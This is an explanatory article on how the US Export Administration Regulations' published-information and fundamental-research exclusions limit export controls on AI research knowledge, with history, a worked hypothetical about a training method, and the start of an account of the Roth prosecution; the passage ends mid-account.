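# How the published-information and fundamental-research exclusions limit US export controls on AI knowledge

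## What the two exclusions say and where they came from

The United States restricts exports of knowledge as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian items that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. A company may need a BIS licence to ship a machine tool abroad, and it may also need one to email the drawings or explain over the telephone how to build the machine.

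Two provisions of the EAR exclude most open science from export control. Section 734.7 excludes technology and software that are already public. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, which is roughly research that the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish. AI researchers release papers, conference talks, source code and, for many models, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of this material is therefore outside export control, whoever receives it.

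The present wording of both sections comes mainly from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in June 2016, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The rule's preamble gives the agency's reasons, and a set of questions and answers under the same title (BIS, 2016) applies the wording to particular cases.

### How an export rule reaches an idea

The EAR apply to "items", which include physical goods, software and technology. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce, use, maintain or repair an item. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), lists forms it can take, including speech, blueprints, formulae and tables. A chip is a physical good, but the know-how for fabricating it is technology, so an engineer who describes the process aloud is passing technology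 on. Information that does not meet the definition is outside the EAR without needing an exclusion. BIS gives the example of information about an item's basic function or purpose.

Technology can be exported without leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, counts three things as exports: sending an item out of the country, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it, and transferring the registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to a foreign party. A release inside the country is called a "deemed export" and counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the engineer has exported the process to India. American citizens,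 lawful permanent residents and some people with protected immigration status do not count as foreign persons.

Technology can be released through a conversation, a letter, or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in the 2016 preamble that a release occurs only when the technology reaches the person, so a foreign employee who could open a file but never does has received nothing. The rule still affects laboratories heavily. Many of the licences that BIS grants for deemed exports involve people doing scientific research, according to its *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*.

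Whether an export needs a licence depends largely on two lists. The Commerce Control List describes items in categories that include electronics, computers and telecommunications. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* sets out the groups within each category, with software in group D and technology in group E. Technology gets onto the list mostly through its connection to a listed item. Under the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, a reprint of the official text, the controls cover technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. An item within BIS's jurisdiction but not on the list carries the label EAR99.

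The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign companies, institutes and other bodies to which nobody may send items subject to the EAR without a licence. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics is on it, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) mentions in discussing a Stanford professor's collaborations.

### The order of the questions

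BIS publishes a sequence of steps for exporters in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*. For a paper, a code file or a conversation, a lawyer can boil them down to four questions:

1. Is it technology or software? Physical goods cannot use either exclusion, and information that is neither technology nor software is already outside the EAR.
2. Is it excluded? The lawyer checks whether another agency has exclusive jurisdiction, as the State Department does over weapons data under its own International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and then whether the material is public or comes from fundamental research.
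3. Is it on the Commerce Control List, and does the listing require a licence for the country in question?
4. Who will receive it, and what will they use it for?

The exclusions come ahead of the lists because of how section 734.3 is built. Paragraph (a) begins with an enormous claim. Every item in the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is every item of US origin anywhere in the world, along with some foreign products made with American inputs. Paragraph (b) then subtracts. The subtraction that matters for science is paragraph (b)(3), which removes information and software that are published, that arise from fundamental research, that a teacher releases in a university catalogue course or its teaching laboratory, or that appear in patents and certain work on technical standards. (It also removes two narrower classes, non-proprietary system descriptions and some telemetry data.)

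Anything that paragraph (b)(3) excludes is not "subject to the EAR", so the questions about lists, countries and recipients do not apply to it. An exclusion is therefore much stronger than the EAR99 label. Suppose an engineer has an unpublished method that is not on the control list. It is EAR99, so the engineer can send it to most of the world without a licence, but not to an organisation on the Entity List. Once the method is published, the engineer can send the published version to that organisation too.

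The sensitivity of the subject does not matter at this stage. BIS gives the example of a scientist who wants to send a foreign journal a paper on research in an area where exports to every country except Canada need a licence. The scientist does not need a licence to send the paper. A lawyer who checked the control list first would find the technology there and could easily conclude that the scientist needs one.

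Americans with public information must still check the prohibition on US persons supporting proliferation, according to *Steps regarding scope of the EAR* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the regulations, as of June 2026). The prohibition concerns conduct, so an American who helps a foreign missile programme cannot defend that help by saying it all came from textbooks. Other legal restrictions, such as Treasury sanctions and the terms of a research contract, also apply.

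Both exclusions are set by regulation. Part 734 describes how far BIS has used its legal authority over exports but states that it does not define the limits of that authority, which leaves open who could narrow the exclusions and how.

### Section 734.7: the routes to publication

Unclassified technology or software is "published" under section 734.7(a) once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section introduces its list of five routes to publication with "such as", so other routes can also qualify. BIS says copyright does not count as a restriction on dissemination, so a paper or program can be published in this sense while its author keeps the rights to it.

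Information is published if anyone who wants it can subscribe to it or buy it. The older text, reproduced in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), also limited the price. COGR is an association of research universities. Material had to be free or sold for no more than the cost of reproducing and distributing it. Under that rule, a consultancy that spent $500 producing a manual on chip plants and sold it for about $15,000 had not published it. The current wording has no price ceiling, although BIS described the 2016 definition as having the same scope as before.

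**Libraries.** The library must be open to the public, and university libraries qualify. Guards and entry checks against theft don't disqualify a library. Readers must also be able to get the document. BIS concludes that a doctoral thesis is unpublished if it is available somewhere at the university but not readily available in the university's library.

A conference talk counts as published if the meeting is generally accessible to the interested public. BIS reads this generously, allowing organisers to charge a fee that reasonably reflects their costs. They may also restrict attendance to people they invite, so long as any technically qualified person can apply and the organisers choose on scientific merit or in order of application. They may ban recordings but not note-taking, because a meeting where nobody can make a personal record is not open. The same rules apply whether the conference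 is in the United States or abroad.

The published-information exclusion covers unlimited distribution "in any form", including posting on a website available to the public. It does not require peer review, a minimum readership or a minimum time online. Posting online is the broadest way to qualify, and the one AI laboratories use most when they release papers and code.

**Submission for publication.** Before a manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm is public, authors can send it to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers and organisers of open conferences, at home or abroad, and to researchers doing fundamental research. They must intend the material to become public if the journal or conference accepts it. Without this provision, an American author might need a licence to have a foreign referee review a paper, which would make the exclusion for the finished article much less useful.

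Treating internet posting as publication raises the worry that people could end a control by violating it. Several commenters raised versions of this concern when BIS proposed the 2016 text. One called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the post might not stay up for long. Another warned of intentional abuse. A third pointed out that, as drafted, the definition seemed to mean that releasing controlled technology to the public would end the control. BIS confirmed that technology or software published under section 734.7 is not subject to the EAR, and it did not add a safeguard.

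BIS explains in its questions and answers that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The owner of a controlled but unclassified method therefore does not need a licence to put it on a public website, and after that nobody needs one to pass on what the website discloses. The owner might well need a licence, however, to send the method privately to a single foreign engineer.

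The definition of "published" is less clear about stolen information. A commenter noted that it did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, but replied only that other laws deal with such cases. It did not say whether a stolen file counts as published once it is posted for everyone.

Section 734.7 has two exceptions. Certain encryption software, and files that let a machine make a gun, can remain under export control after publication.

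### Section 734.8: results that are not public yet

Before publication, research results exist for months or years in notebooks, draft code and conversations between colleagues, and in an American laboratory many of those colleagues are foreign citizens. If only published information were exempt, the deemed-export rule would apply to those conversations. Section 734.8 covers the period before publication by excluding technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research and are "intended to be published".

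Section 734.8 defines fundamental research as scientific, engineering or mathematical work of a kind whose results researchers normally publish and share freely in their field. The researchers must also have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. The exclusion requires that the results be intended for publication, and they count as intended for publication to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. A scientist who hopes to publish but has signed away the right to do so therefore fails the test.

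A foreign graduate student can work on such a project without a licence, provided that any information given to the researchers is also meant for publication. A professor can tell a visiting Chinese expert on ceramics about last week's results, or write about them to a colleague in Iran, without a BIS licence. BIS cautions that the professor "should probably assume" that somebody will later debrief the Chinese visitor about anything of military value. The agency evidently understood that useful knowledge would leave the country this way, but it still did not require a licence for the conversation.

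Most of the hard cases concern prepublication review, in which a sponsor, employer or government checks results before they are published. Some, but not all, of these reviews remove the exclusion.

| Review or decision | Status of the results under the EAR |
|---|---|
| A check that the paper will not compromise patent rights, with no more than a temporary delay | Excluded |
| A sponsor's check that the paper does not reveal proprietary information which the sponsor supplied | Excluded |
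| A federal agency or federally funded research centre's own release system for its scientists | Excluded |
| A security review that researchers accepted in a government contract | Excluded if they comply. Anything the government withholds, or that they release in breach, is subject to the EAR |
| A sponsor's or employer's review to decide whether to keep the results as trade secrets | Subject to the EAR |
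| A researcher's own decision to leave out details for security reasons | The omitted details are subject to the EAR, and the rest is excluded |

The rule for private sponsors is fairly clear. A sponsor may protect information it brought to the project and delay publication to file a patent without losing the exclusion, but it may not keep the choice of whether the new results are published at all. According to BIS, reviewing the results for that purpose defeats the exclusion even if the sponsor could withhold them only with the researcher's voluntary cooperation.

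Government reviewers can impose more restrictions. The Defense Department can take 90 days to read a draft and require its approval for any foreign team member, and the work still qualifies if the researchers follow those terms. Researchers who break the terms and export the results face penalties under the EAR as well as any for breach of contract.

A delay in publication alone does not matter much. The draft of the 2016 rule would have required freedom to publish without restriction "or delay". A commenter replied that papers are delayed for many reasons unrelated to sensitivity, and BIS removed those words.

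The status of a result can also change. Under a note to section 734.8, a result becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary, but that decision does not affect earlier exports. The result qualifies for the exclusion again when the restrictions expire or the sponsor lifts them.

### Companies can use it too

Section 734.8 can apply to research at companies and federal laboratories as well as universities. Its definition of fundamental research does not mention any type of institution, and the note on changes of mind refers to "a researcher, institution or company". BIS states in its answers that industry and federal laboratories also perform fundamental research, and that research qualifies because of its type and the freedom to publish it, not where it is done.

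Corporate research could already qualify as fundamental research before 2016. The 2001 text in COGR's handout has a paragraph headed "Corporate research", under which a company's work qualified when, and to the extent that, its scientists were free to make the results public. The 2016 rule merged separate provisions for universities, federal laboratories and businesses into one. BIS explained in the preamble that the separate provisions largely repeated the same criteria, and that the text should mention the place of research only where it changed the legal result. Five commenters supported applying the concept regardless of place.

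Accredited American universities keep one advantage, which is that BIS presumes their research is fundamental. Eleven commenters wanted that presumption to stay in the regulation, but BIS moved it to the questions and answers, reasoning that it could not affect the outcome because exclusion depends only on whether the research meets the criteria. That logic is correct, but the presumption still helps people who must decide quickly, and without a lawyer, whether they can talk to a visitor.

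A company scientist has no such starting point, and usually has an employer with a financial interest in secrecy. In 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) considered the case of a corporate laser researcher who had to submit all results to the company for review and wanted to discuss them with a colleague from Vietnam. It concluded that the researcher probably needed a licence. The 2016 answer to the same question is that the researcher "may" need one. Both answers depend on whether the employer could withhold the results after reviewing them. Once the company has cleared all the results for release and the researcher intends to publish them, the conversation can go ahead, even if the paper has not appeared.

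The 2016 rule made one change directly useful to AI laboratories by adding "software" throughout section 734.8, which in draft had covered only "technology". Thirty-two commenters had objected to the draft wording, some arguing that scientists may write up a finding in a computer language as well as in a natural one. BIS also added mathematics to the definition of fundamental research after one of its technical advisory committees suggested it.

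### Soviet spies and the Corson report

The exclusions grew out of a Cold War argument about whether American openness was arming the Soviet Union. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 column in Physics Today, dates the start of that argument to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. By the early 1980s, universities were accused of being part of a "soft underbelly" (a phrase quoted in the China Research Center's *Scholars or Spies?*) because they jealously guarded their freedom from government regulation.

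The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. In its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel accepted much of the government's case, including that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it directly relevant to weapons, and had given some exchange visitors intelligence assignments. But the panel found a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little to the problem. It also doubted that controls would work for long, given how many other channels the Soviets had. It preferred "security by accomplishment," which meant staying ahead by doing better science and accepting that rivals would read some of it.

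The panel did not argue for total openness. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions together:

- It was developing quickly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had direct military applications, or had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
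- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For work that met all four criteria and that the government would not classify, the panel proposed mild contractual limits. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from the project and take up to 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel expected few such "gray areas" and advised against using the EAR or ITAR to control them in government-funded university research. It recommended that unclassified information available inside the United States be exportable without an individual licence, because in practice such information was also available abroad.

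Three years later President Reagan chose a simpler approach that left out the gray area. National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), set a policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies were to use classification. They were to decide on it before awarding a grant and to review their grants periodically afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* reported that the directive's language seemed aimed at practices such as stamping unclassified research "sensitive" to keep foreigners away from it.

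The directive relieved scientists, though not all of them trusted it. The article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* claimed to find a loophole in the directive and in the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers. The ban on restricting unclassified research clearly leaves one opening, because it applies "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes" and export control rests on statutes. A commenter on the 2015 draft of the definitions rule argued that the government could restrict the research it funds only by classifying it. BIS replied in the 2016 final rule that this was incorrect and that it had authority under the EAR to control unclassified technology.

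The directive is still in force. The National Academies recorded in a later report that Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it as national security adviser after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and that Ashton Carter later did so at the Pentagon. Directive 189 covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It does not cover AI research that a company pays for itself, so the company's protection comes from the wording of the EAR.

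A Commerce rule effective in October 1989 already covered public information, fundamental research and corporate research in terms close to today's. The rule survives in *General License GTDA* (1990), a copy that CREN, an academic computer network, circulated to its members. It gave everyone standing permission, called a general licence, to send such information anywhere, though a few of the general prohibitions still applied to anyone who used the licence. By 2001 the regulations had replaced this permission with an exclusion, so the information was no longer subject to the EAR at all.

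### What the exclusions never covered

Neither exclusion applies to physical objects. Two commenters on the 2015 draft asked BIS to extend the fundamental-research exclusion to goods produced by the research. BIS refused in the final rule, saying that the policy behind the exclusion concerns only technology and software. In its questions and answers, BIS gives the example of a British and American university project on Marburg virus, with no limits on publication. The two teams can discuss methods and results freely, and foreign members can work in the American laboratory, but sending virus samples to Britain requires a licence. Likewise, publishing a paper about a computer chip does not exempt the chip from export controls.

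Both exclusions also leave out classified information. Section 734.7 applies only to unclassified material, so posting a classified document online does not make it "published". The fundamental-research exclusion requires that researchers be free to publish, and those who have accepted secrecy on national-security grounds are not.

The exclusion in section 734.8 covers what research produces, but not controlled technology or software that researchers receive to do the work. This is the limit that catches researchers most easily. Suppose a company wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese citizen. BIS says the EAR do not apply to the sharing if the agreement lets the university publish that information freely. If the parties have agreed not to publish it, the company must work out whether it needs a licence before sharing it, even though the group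 may be free to publish its own findings.

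## A training method on its way from a company laboratory to arXiv

Suppose a researcher at an American AI company finds a way to train a language model to the same standard with half the computing power. The researcher describes the method in a two-page internal note. Over the following year it goes from that note to arXiv, the free online archive where most AI researchers post their papers. Its status under the EAR changes with the company's plans for it, even though the method stays the same.

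As of December 2026, no entry on the Commerce Control List covers a general training method. The closest was 4E091, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but not necessarily their architecture or other code, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. BIS removed that entry on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The method is therefore EAR99 if it is subject to the EAR at all.

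The company trains on advanced chips that are on the list, and some entries cover technology for the "use" of a listed item, but instructions for training a model on a chip would not normally qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts information as "use" technology only if it covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together, unless the entry names fewer of them.

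Suppose BIS lists the method and requires a licence for every country except Canada. It could do so quickly, because BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lets it put technology in a temporary series of entries, numbered 0E521, while it decides on a permanent classification.

| Stage | Subject to the EAR? | Licence needed today? | Licence needed if BIS lists the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
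| 1. Secret internal note | Yes | Generally no | Not while only US persons in the United States read it |
| 2. Shared with a Chinese colleague in California | Yes, unless the company has cleared it for publication | Generally no | Yes, if it is still subject to the EAR |
| 3. Draft sent to a Swiss co-author | No, if the authors intend to publish | No | No |
| 4. Under review at an open conference | No | No | No |
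| 5. On arXiv with code | No | No | No |
| 6. Engineering detail left out of the paper | Yes | Generally no | Yes, for any foreign person except a Canadian |

"Generally no" allows for restrictions that apply even to EAR99 technology, such as the Entity List, embargoes and the rules on weapons work. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, BIS can also write to a single company and require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. None of these restrictions applies at stages 3 to 5, because the method is then outside the EAR.

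### Inside the company

On the day of the discovery, the note's status depends on the company's publication policy. At most companies, a manager can decide to keep a result as a trade secret, so the researcher is not free to publish and the note is subject to the EAR from the start. At a laboratory that lets its scientists publish whatever they like after a patent check, the same note would be outside the EAR. If that laboratory later decided to keep the method to itself, the method would become subject to the EAR at that point under Note 2 to section 734.8(a).

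Being subject to the EAR places little burden on the company while the note stays where it is. Passing it to another US person in the United States is not an export. Sending it to an American employee in the London office is not an export either, if the company secures the file with end-to-end encryption that meets the EAR's standard. Without that encryption, the same message is an export to Britain. If a British engineer in the London office opens the file, that releases the technology to a foreign person, even if the file was sent encrypted.

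The foreign colleague in stage 2 is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Explaining the method to the colleague over lunch is a deemed export to China. According to BIS guidance, this needs a licence only if the technology is controlled and sending it to China would need one. The method is not listed today, so the company does not need a licence. If BIS listed it, the company would need one before anyone explained the method to the colleague.

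The company would then have to know which passport each team member holds. BIS notes in its licensing guidelines that deemed exports come up most often in employment. Giving the colleague a compiled version of the training program would not be a deemed export, since the rule covers source code but not object code, the form a machine runs. That helps very little in AI, where researchers routinely read and change source code.

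The company can avoid the licence more simply by clearing the whole method for publication. Once the researcher is free to publish it and intends to, the two colleagues can discuss it immediately, even if nobody has started writing the paper. Section 734.8 sets no deadline for publishing. If the company later changes its mind, the method becomes subject to the EAR again, but the earlier conversations remain lawful. The intention to publish must be real, and a company that cleared every result but published none would have trouble convincing an investigator that it was.

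### From draft to public paper

The researcher now wants someone outside the company to test the method, and invites a professor at a Swiss university to join as co-author. If the authors intend to publish the draft, it counts as a submission for publication and is outside the EAR, even if the method is on the control list.

Two mistakes could put the email back under the EAR. The first is sending the draft while the company's lawyers are still deciding whether to keep the method secret, because it is then hard to claim that the draft was sent with the intention of publishing it. The second is attaching material that the paper will not include, such as training logs and heavily optimised code. The draft is outside the EAR, but these attachments are unpublished technology, and sending them to Switzerland is an ordinary export.

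At stage 4 the authors submit the paper to a conference without knowing who will review it or in which country. A licensing system that depends on the recipient's nationality would be hard to apply to anonymous reviewers, but the exclusion for submissions to open conferences means the authors do not need to find out who they are. Some conferences settle the matter earlier by making submissions public before accepting them. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning meetings, posts them on a public website during review.

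Suppose instead that the reviews are private, the conference rejects the paper, and the company then decides to keep the method. The method is subject to the EAR from then on, but the foreign reviewers have already read it lawfully. In theory, a reviewer in Paris who later forwarded the paper to Beijing would be reexporting American technology, and would need a licence if the method is on the list. BIS is very unlikely to discover this, let alone enforce the licence requirement.

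The paper does get accepted, and the company posts it on arXiv with working code. Now the method is public. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* (2020) takes the position that openly released source code, compiled programs, specifications and hardware design files all count as published. (Projects with non-standard cryptography may have one more step to take.)

The code must be open to everyone. If the company made people apply for access and promise not to share the files, it would be restricting further dissemination, and the code would not count as published. BIS applies the same test to factory tours. Technology that visitors learn about on a tour may count as published if the tour is open to all of the public, including the company's competitors, and any fee covers only the cost of running it. A company that shows its method only to five chosen partners has therefore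 not published it.

After the arXiv post, adding the method to the control list would not affect the paper. Taking the paper down would probably not bring it under the controls either, because the definition covers technology that "has been made available to the public", which includes past availability. Copies would also be widespread by then.

The company can publish the method without giving up ownership. If it files for a patent before posting the paper, it could still sue an American competitor for using the method without permission. Once a patent office publishes the application, section 734.10 separately excludes the technology in it from the EAR. BIS explains that export controls could not restrict access to this information because anyone can take it from the public record. The exclusion does not cover a patent application under an invention secrecy order, which the government can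 impose on sensitive inventions.

### What the paper leaves out

Papers about training methods are rarely complete. This one gives the equations, a reference implementation and results on modest-sized models. It leaves out the settings the company found for its largest model, the code that makes the method run fast on 50,000 chips, and the list of what went wrong.

That material is still subject to the EAR, although the published part is not. BIS reasons similarly about modified products. In its example, a company adapts a civil aircraft switch for use in military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its civilian classification, and only the extra technology needed for the military version falls under the stricter entry.

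If BIS listed the training method after publication, the entry would cover only the withheld details. An engineer could send the paper to anyone, but would need a licence to tell a reader in Germany which settings the company used at full scale. The entry would also cover any later improvement that the company did not publish, because it would be new technology that the paper does not disclose.

### Who decides when control ends

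A company with an ordinary privately funded method can keep it secret, which leaves it within BIS's jurisdiction, or publish all or part of it, which removes what is published from that jurisdiction. The company does not need the government's approval, and the EAR do not require anyone to tell BIS that the method exists.

BIS consistently says that publishing a technology already on the list does not require its permission. One of its answers concerns a researcher at a government-owned, contractor-run centre whose unpublished results have not qualified as fundamental research. BIS tells the researcher to get a licence or qualify for an exception before sharing the results with foreign nationals, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public". BIS also says that the EAR do not restrict a scientist's ability to publish research results. It says that a federally funded scientist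 who sends a paper to a foreign conference in breach of the funding agreement does not violate the EAR, but may face other penalties.

Telling one engineer in Munich about the method can need a licence, while telling everybody does not. This looks backwards if the control is meant to keep foreigners from learning the method. In 2015 the State Department proposed a stricter rule for weapons data, under which material released without government authorisation would not have counted as public. The Bureau of Industry and Security received thirty comments opposing that provision but set them aside because its own rule had no equivalent, according to its 2016 preamble.

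A contract with the Defense Department may limit the company's control over the outcome. The government can also classify information, but the executive order on classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. That would not normally include a training method that a company developed with its own money.

A company that is unsure of the method's status can ask BIS for advice, but under section 734.3(d), nobody may rely on a BIS classification or advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. The company's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide whether the regulations apply to the method.

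### Leaks and theft

Suppose the company keeps the note secret, but an employee posts it on a public forum without permission. Section 734.7 does not specify who must do the publishing. Read literally, it would treat the note as "published" because the note is now available to the public without restriction. A company or prosecutor could reply that a thief cannot decide for the owner to publish. BIS left such cases to "other laws and regulations", so it has not clearly supported either reading.

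The agency is clearer about hacking. Anyone who uses a password or other access information to release technology, to themselves or to another person, needs the same authorisation as an exporter would. According to the BIS preamble, the hacker causes the release, and the unwitting company whose database was hacked is not responsible for it. A foreign hacker who stole a listed method would therefore violate American export law as well as any other laws broken in the theft.

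An employee who sends a note on an unlisted (EAR99) method to a foreign rival that is not on the Entity List has probably not broken the EAR, but trade-secret law can still protect the employer. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three conditions for a trade secret: the information is not generally known, it has economic value because it is not publicly known, and the holder takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. The Economic Espionage Act adds criminal penalties for stealing trade secrets.

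A company that publishes its method also loses the trade secret, so it has a strong commercial reason to hesitate. In practice, this concern has restrained AI publication far more than the EAR have.

### What laboratories choose to publish

The best-known case of a company publishing a valuable method is the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They posted the paper on arXiv, presented it at a major conference and released code. Google also obtained a patent. The paper reported better translation than earlier systems with a small fraction of the training computation, so the transformer resembles this section's hypothetical method in its results as well as its legal route. OpenAI used the architecture in its first GPT model a year later.

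Laboratories have since begun to disclose much less about their research. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to the newspaper's sources, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

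Laboratories that tightened publication for commercial reasons have also brought more of their research under BIS's jurisdiction, presumably without intending to. If managers review whether a result should be published at all, it remains subject to the EAR until they approve it. A six-month delay by itself may not matter much. The change has had little practical effect so far because the methods are not on the control list, but it would matter a great deal if BIS listed them.

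Companies still disclose a good deal about their models in 2026, but selectively. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is one of the most basic facts about a model, yet Kaplan said public estimates of it had typically been too high for these models. He gave only an upper limit for most of them, and did not explain how Anthropic built such capable models with so little compute.

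### What a published method is worth to a rival

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth of the compute to reach the same performance a year later.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years, or between four and five months. A method that halves the compute, like the one in the example, is therefore roughly equivalent to four or five months of the whole field's progress. Over a six-month embargo, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 2.4. These figures are averages, and the estimate combines published and secret ideas, so it doesn't show how much of the progress spreads through papers.

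A rival that adopts the method can train as if it had twice as many chips. This matters most to a company that cannot buy more of them, and American controls on advanced chips have put Chinese laboratories in that position. The rival also saves the compute needed to find the method, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The company may have run hundreds of experiments on ideas that failed before it found this one.

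DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had cut down to satisfy American export rules. The model is a transformer that uses a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. Google researchers had developed that technique for large language models in 2017. DeepSeek also credited Meta researchers with the idea of training the model to predict several words ahead. These methods all came from public papers, so DeepSeek needed no American licence to use them.

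However, DeepSeek combined American methods with substantial advances of its own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hardware limits pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and cites work on H800 chips as evidence that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. If that is right, the chip controls increased the value of knowledge that the EAR do not restrict.

American laboratories also use methods published by Chinese ones. In 2017 OpenAI published PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a second model to judge how well the first is doing. In 2024 DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO, a variant that needs less computation because it does without the second model. Instead, the model being trained writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory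 in Seattle, used GRPO to train its open Tülu 3.1 model in 2025, and Nvidia used it to train a reasoning model in its Nemotron family. The EAR do not regulate imports, so American laboratories can read and use Chinese papers without asking BIS.

This exchange complicates any estimate of how much the exclusions harm the United States. An American company helped a Chinese competitor by publishing PPO, and American developers then got a cheaper method in return. Nobody has a good way to weigh the harm against the benefit. The balance may also be shifting, since American companies now withhold more, while the leading Chinese laboratories have kept publishing detailed reports.

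### What a paper cannot teach

Muon, a real method, is similar to the imaginary one. It is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, described it in a blog post in December 2024 and also released code. Muon was never secret, and under section 734.7 a public blog post counts as published just as a journal article does. Less than three months after the post, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that in its experiments Muon needed only about half the training compute of AdamW, the standard optimiser.

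But Moonshot had to do more than copy the code to save half its compute. To make Muon work on larger models, the company's researchers added weight decay, which stops the weights from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates for different parts of the network. When they scaled up again for their Kimi K2 model in 2025, some of the model's internal values grew out of control, and they had to invent another fix. The public post had given them the idea and a working example, but they needed a skilled team and a lot of compute to work out the remaining changes.

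They then published the fixes, so the next laboratory could skip that work. The line between what can be learned from a paper and what takes practice can therefore move. For example, a setting that only a few engineers know may appear in a paper's appendix within months.

Two recent analyses differ on how much this skill protects a leading company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. On that view, an employee could explain the core of the training method in a minute, and the decision to publish matters a lot. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* puts more weight on tacit expertise, the know-how that people carry from job to job even when confidentiality agreements stop them from disclosing specifics. It cites research finding that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022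 had been undergraduates in China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) likewise predicts that export controls on AI knowledge will weaken as experts move to whichever countries offer the best pay and the most computing power.

Muon suggests that both are partly right. The idea was small and spread within weeks, and a strong team could rebuild the missing skill in months. A weaker team might have read the same blog post and failed to make the method work.

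The EAR are poorly suited to controlling that kind of skill. They cover technology and, apart from some weapons-related and similar restrictions, do not control services as such. An engineer who leaves for a laboratory in Shanghai and brings good judgement about which experiments to run has not obviously exported anything. If the engineer explains the company's unpublished settings to the new team, that is a release of technology. BIS's 2015 draft had a separate paragraph on Americans abroad who reveal technology by applying knowledge they acquired at home, but BIS left it out of the final rule because the provisions on inspection and conversation already covered such disclosures. Today the engineer would need a licence for such a release only if one of the special restrictions applied, for example if the laboratory was on the Entity List.

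## University research: the Roth conviction and new conditions on federal funding

BIS presumes that research at accredited American universities is fundamental, but a contract can override that presumption. In 2008 a federal jury in Knoxville convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, of illegally exporting military data. Most of the charges concerned information that two of his graduate students had seen. According to Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets*, this was the first time the government had used the Arms Export Control Act against someone for sharing restricted data, rather than hardware, with foreigners at a university.

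The Act governs weapons, so the case arose under the State Department's ITAR rather than the EAR. The ITAR also exempt fundamental research at universities, but on stricter terms.

### The drone contract

Roth studied plasma, an electrically charged gas. A plasma actuator uses it to push the air flowing over a wing, and could steer a small aircraft without moving flaps. Roth and a former student, Daniel Sherman, had already published a paper on the physics when the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company, in 2004 to design actuators for small military drones. Sherman was one of the company's principals, and Roth owned a minority share.

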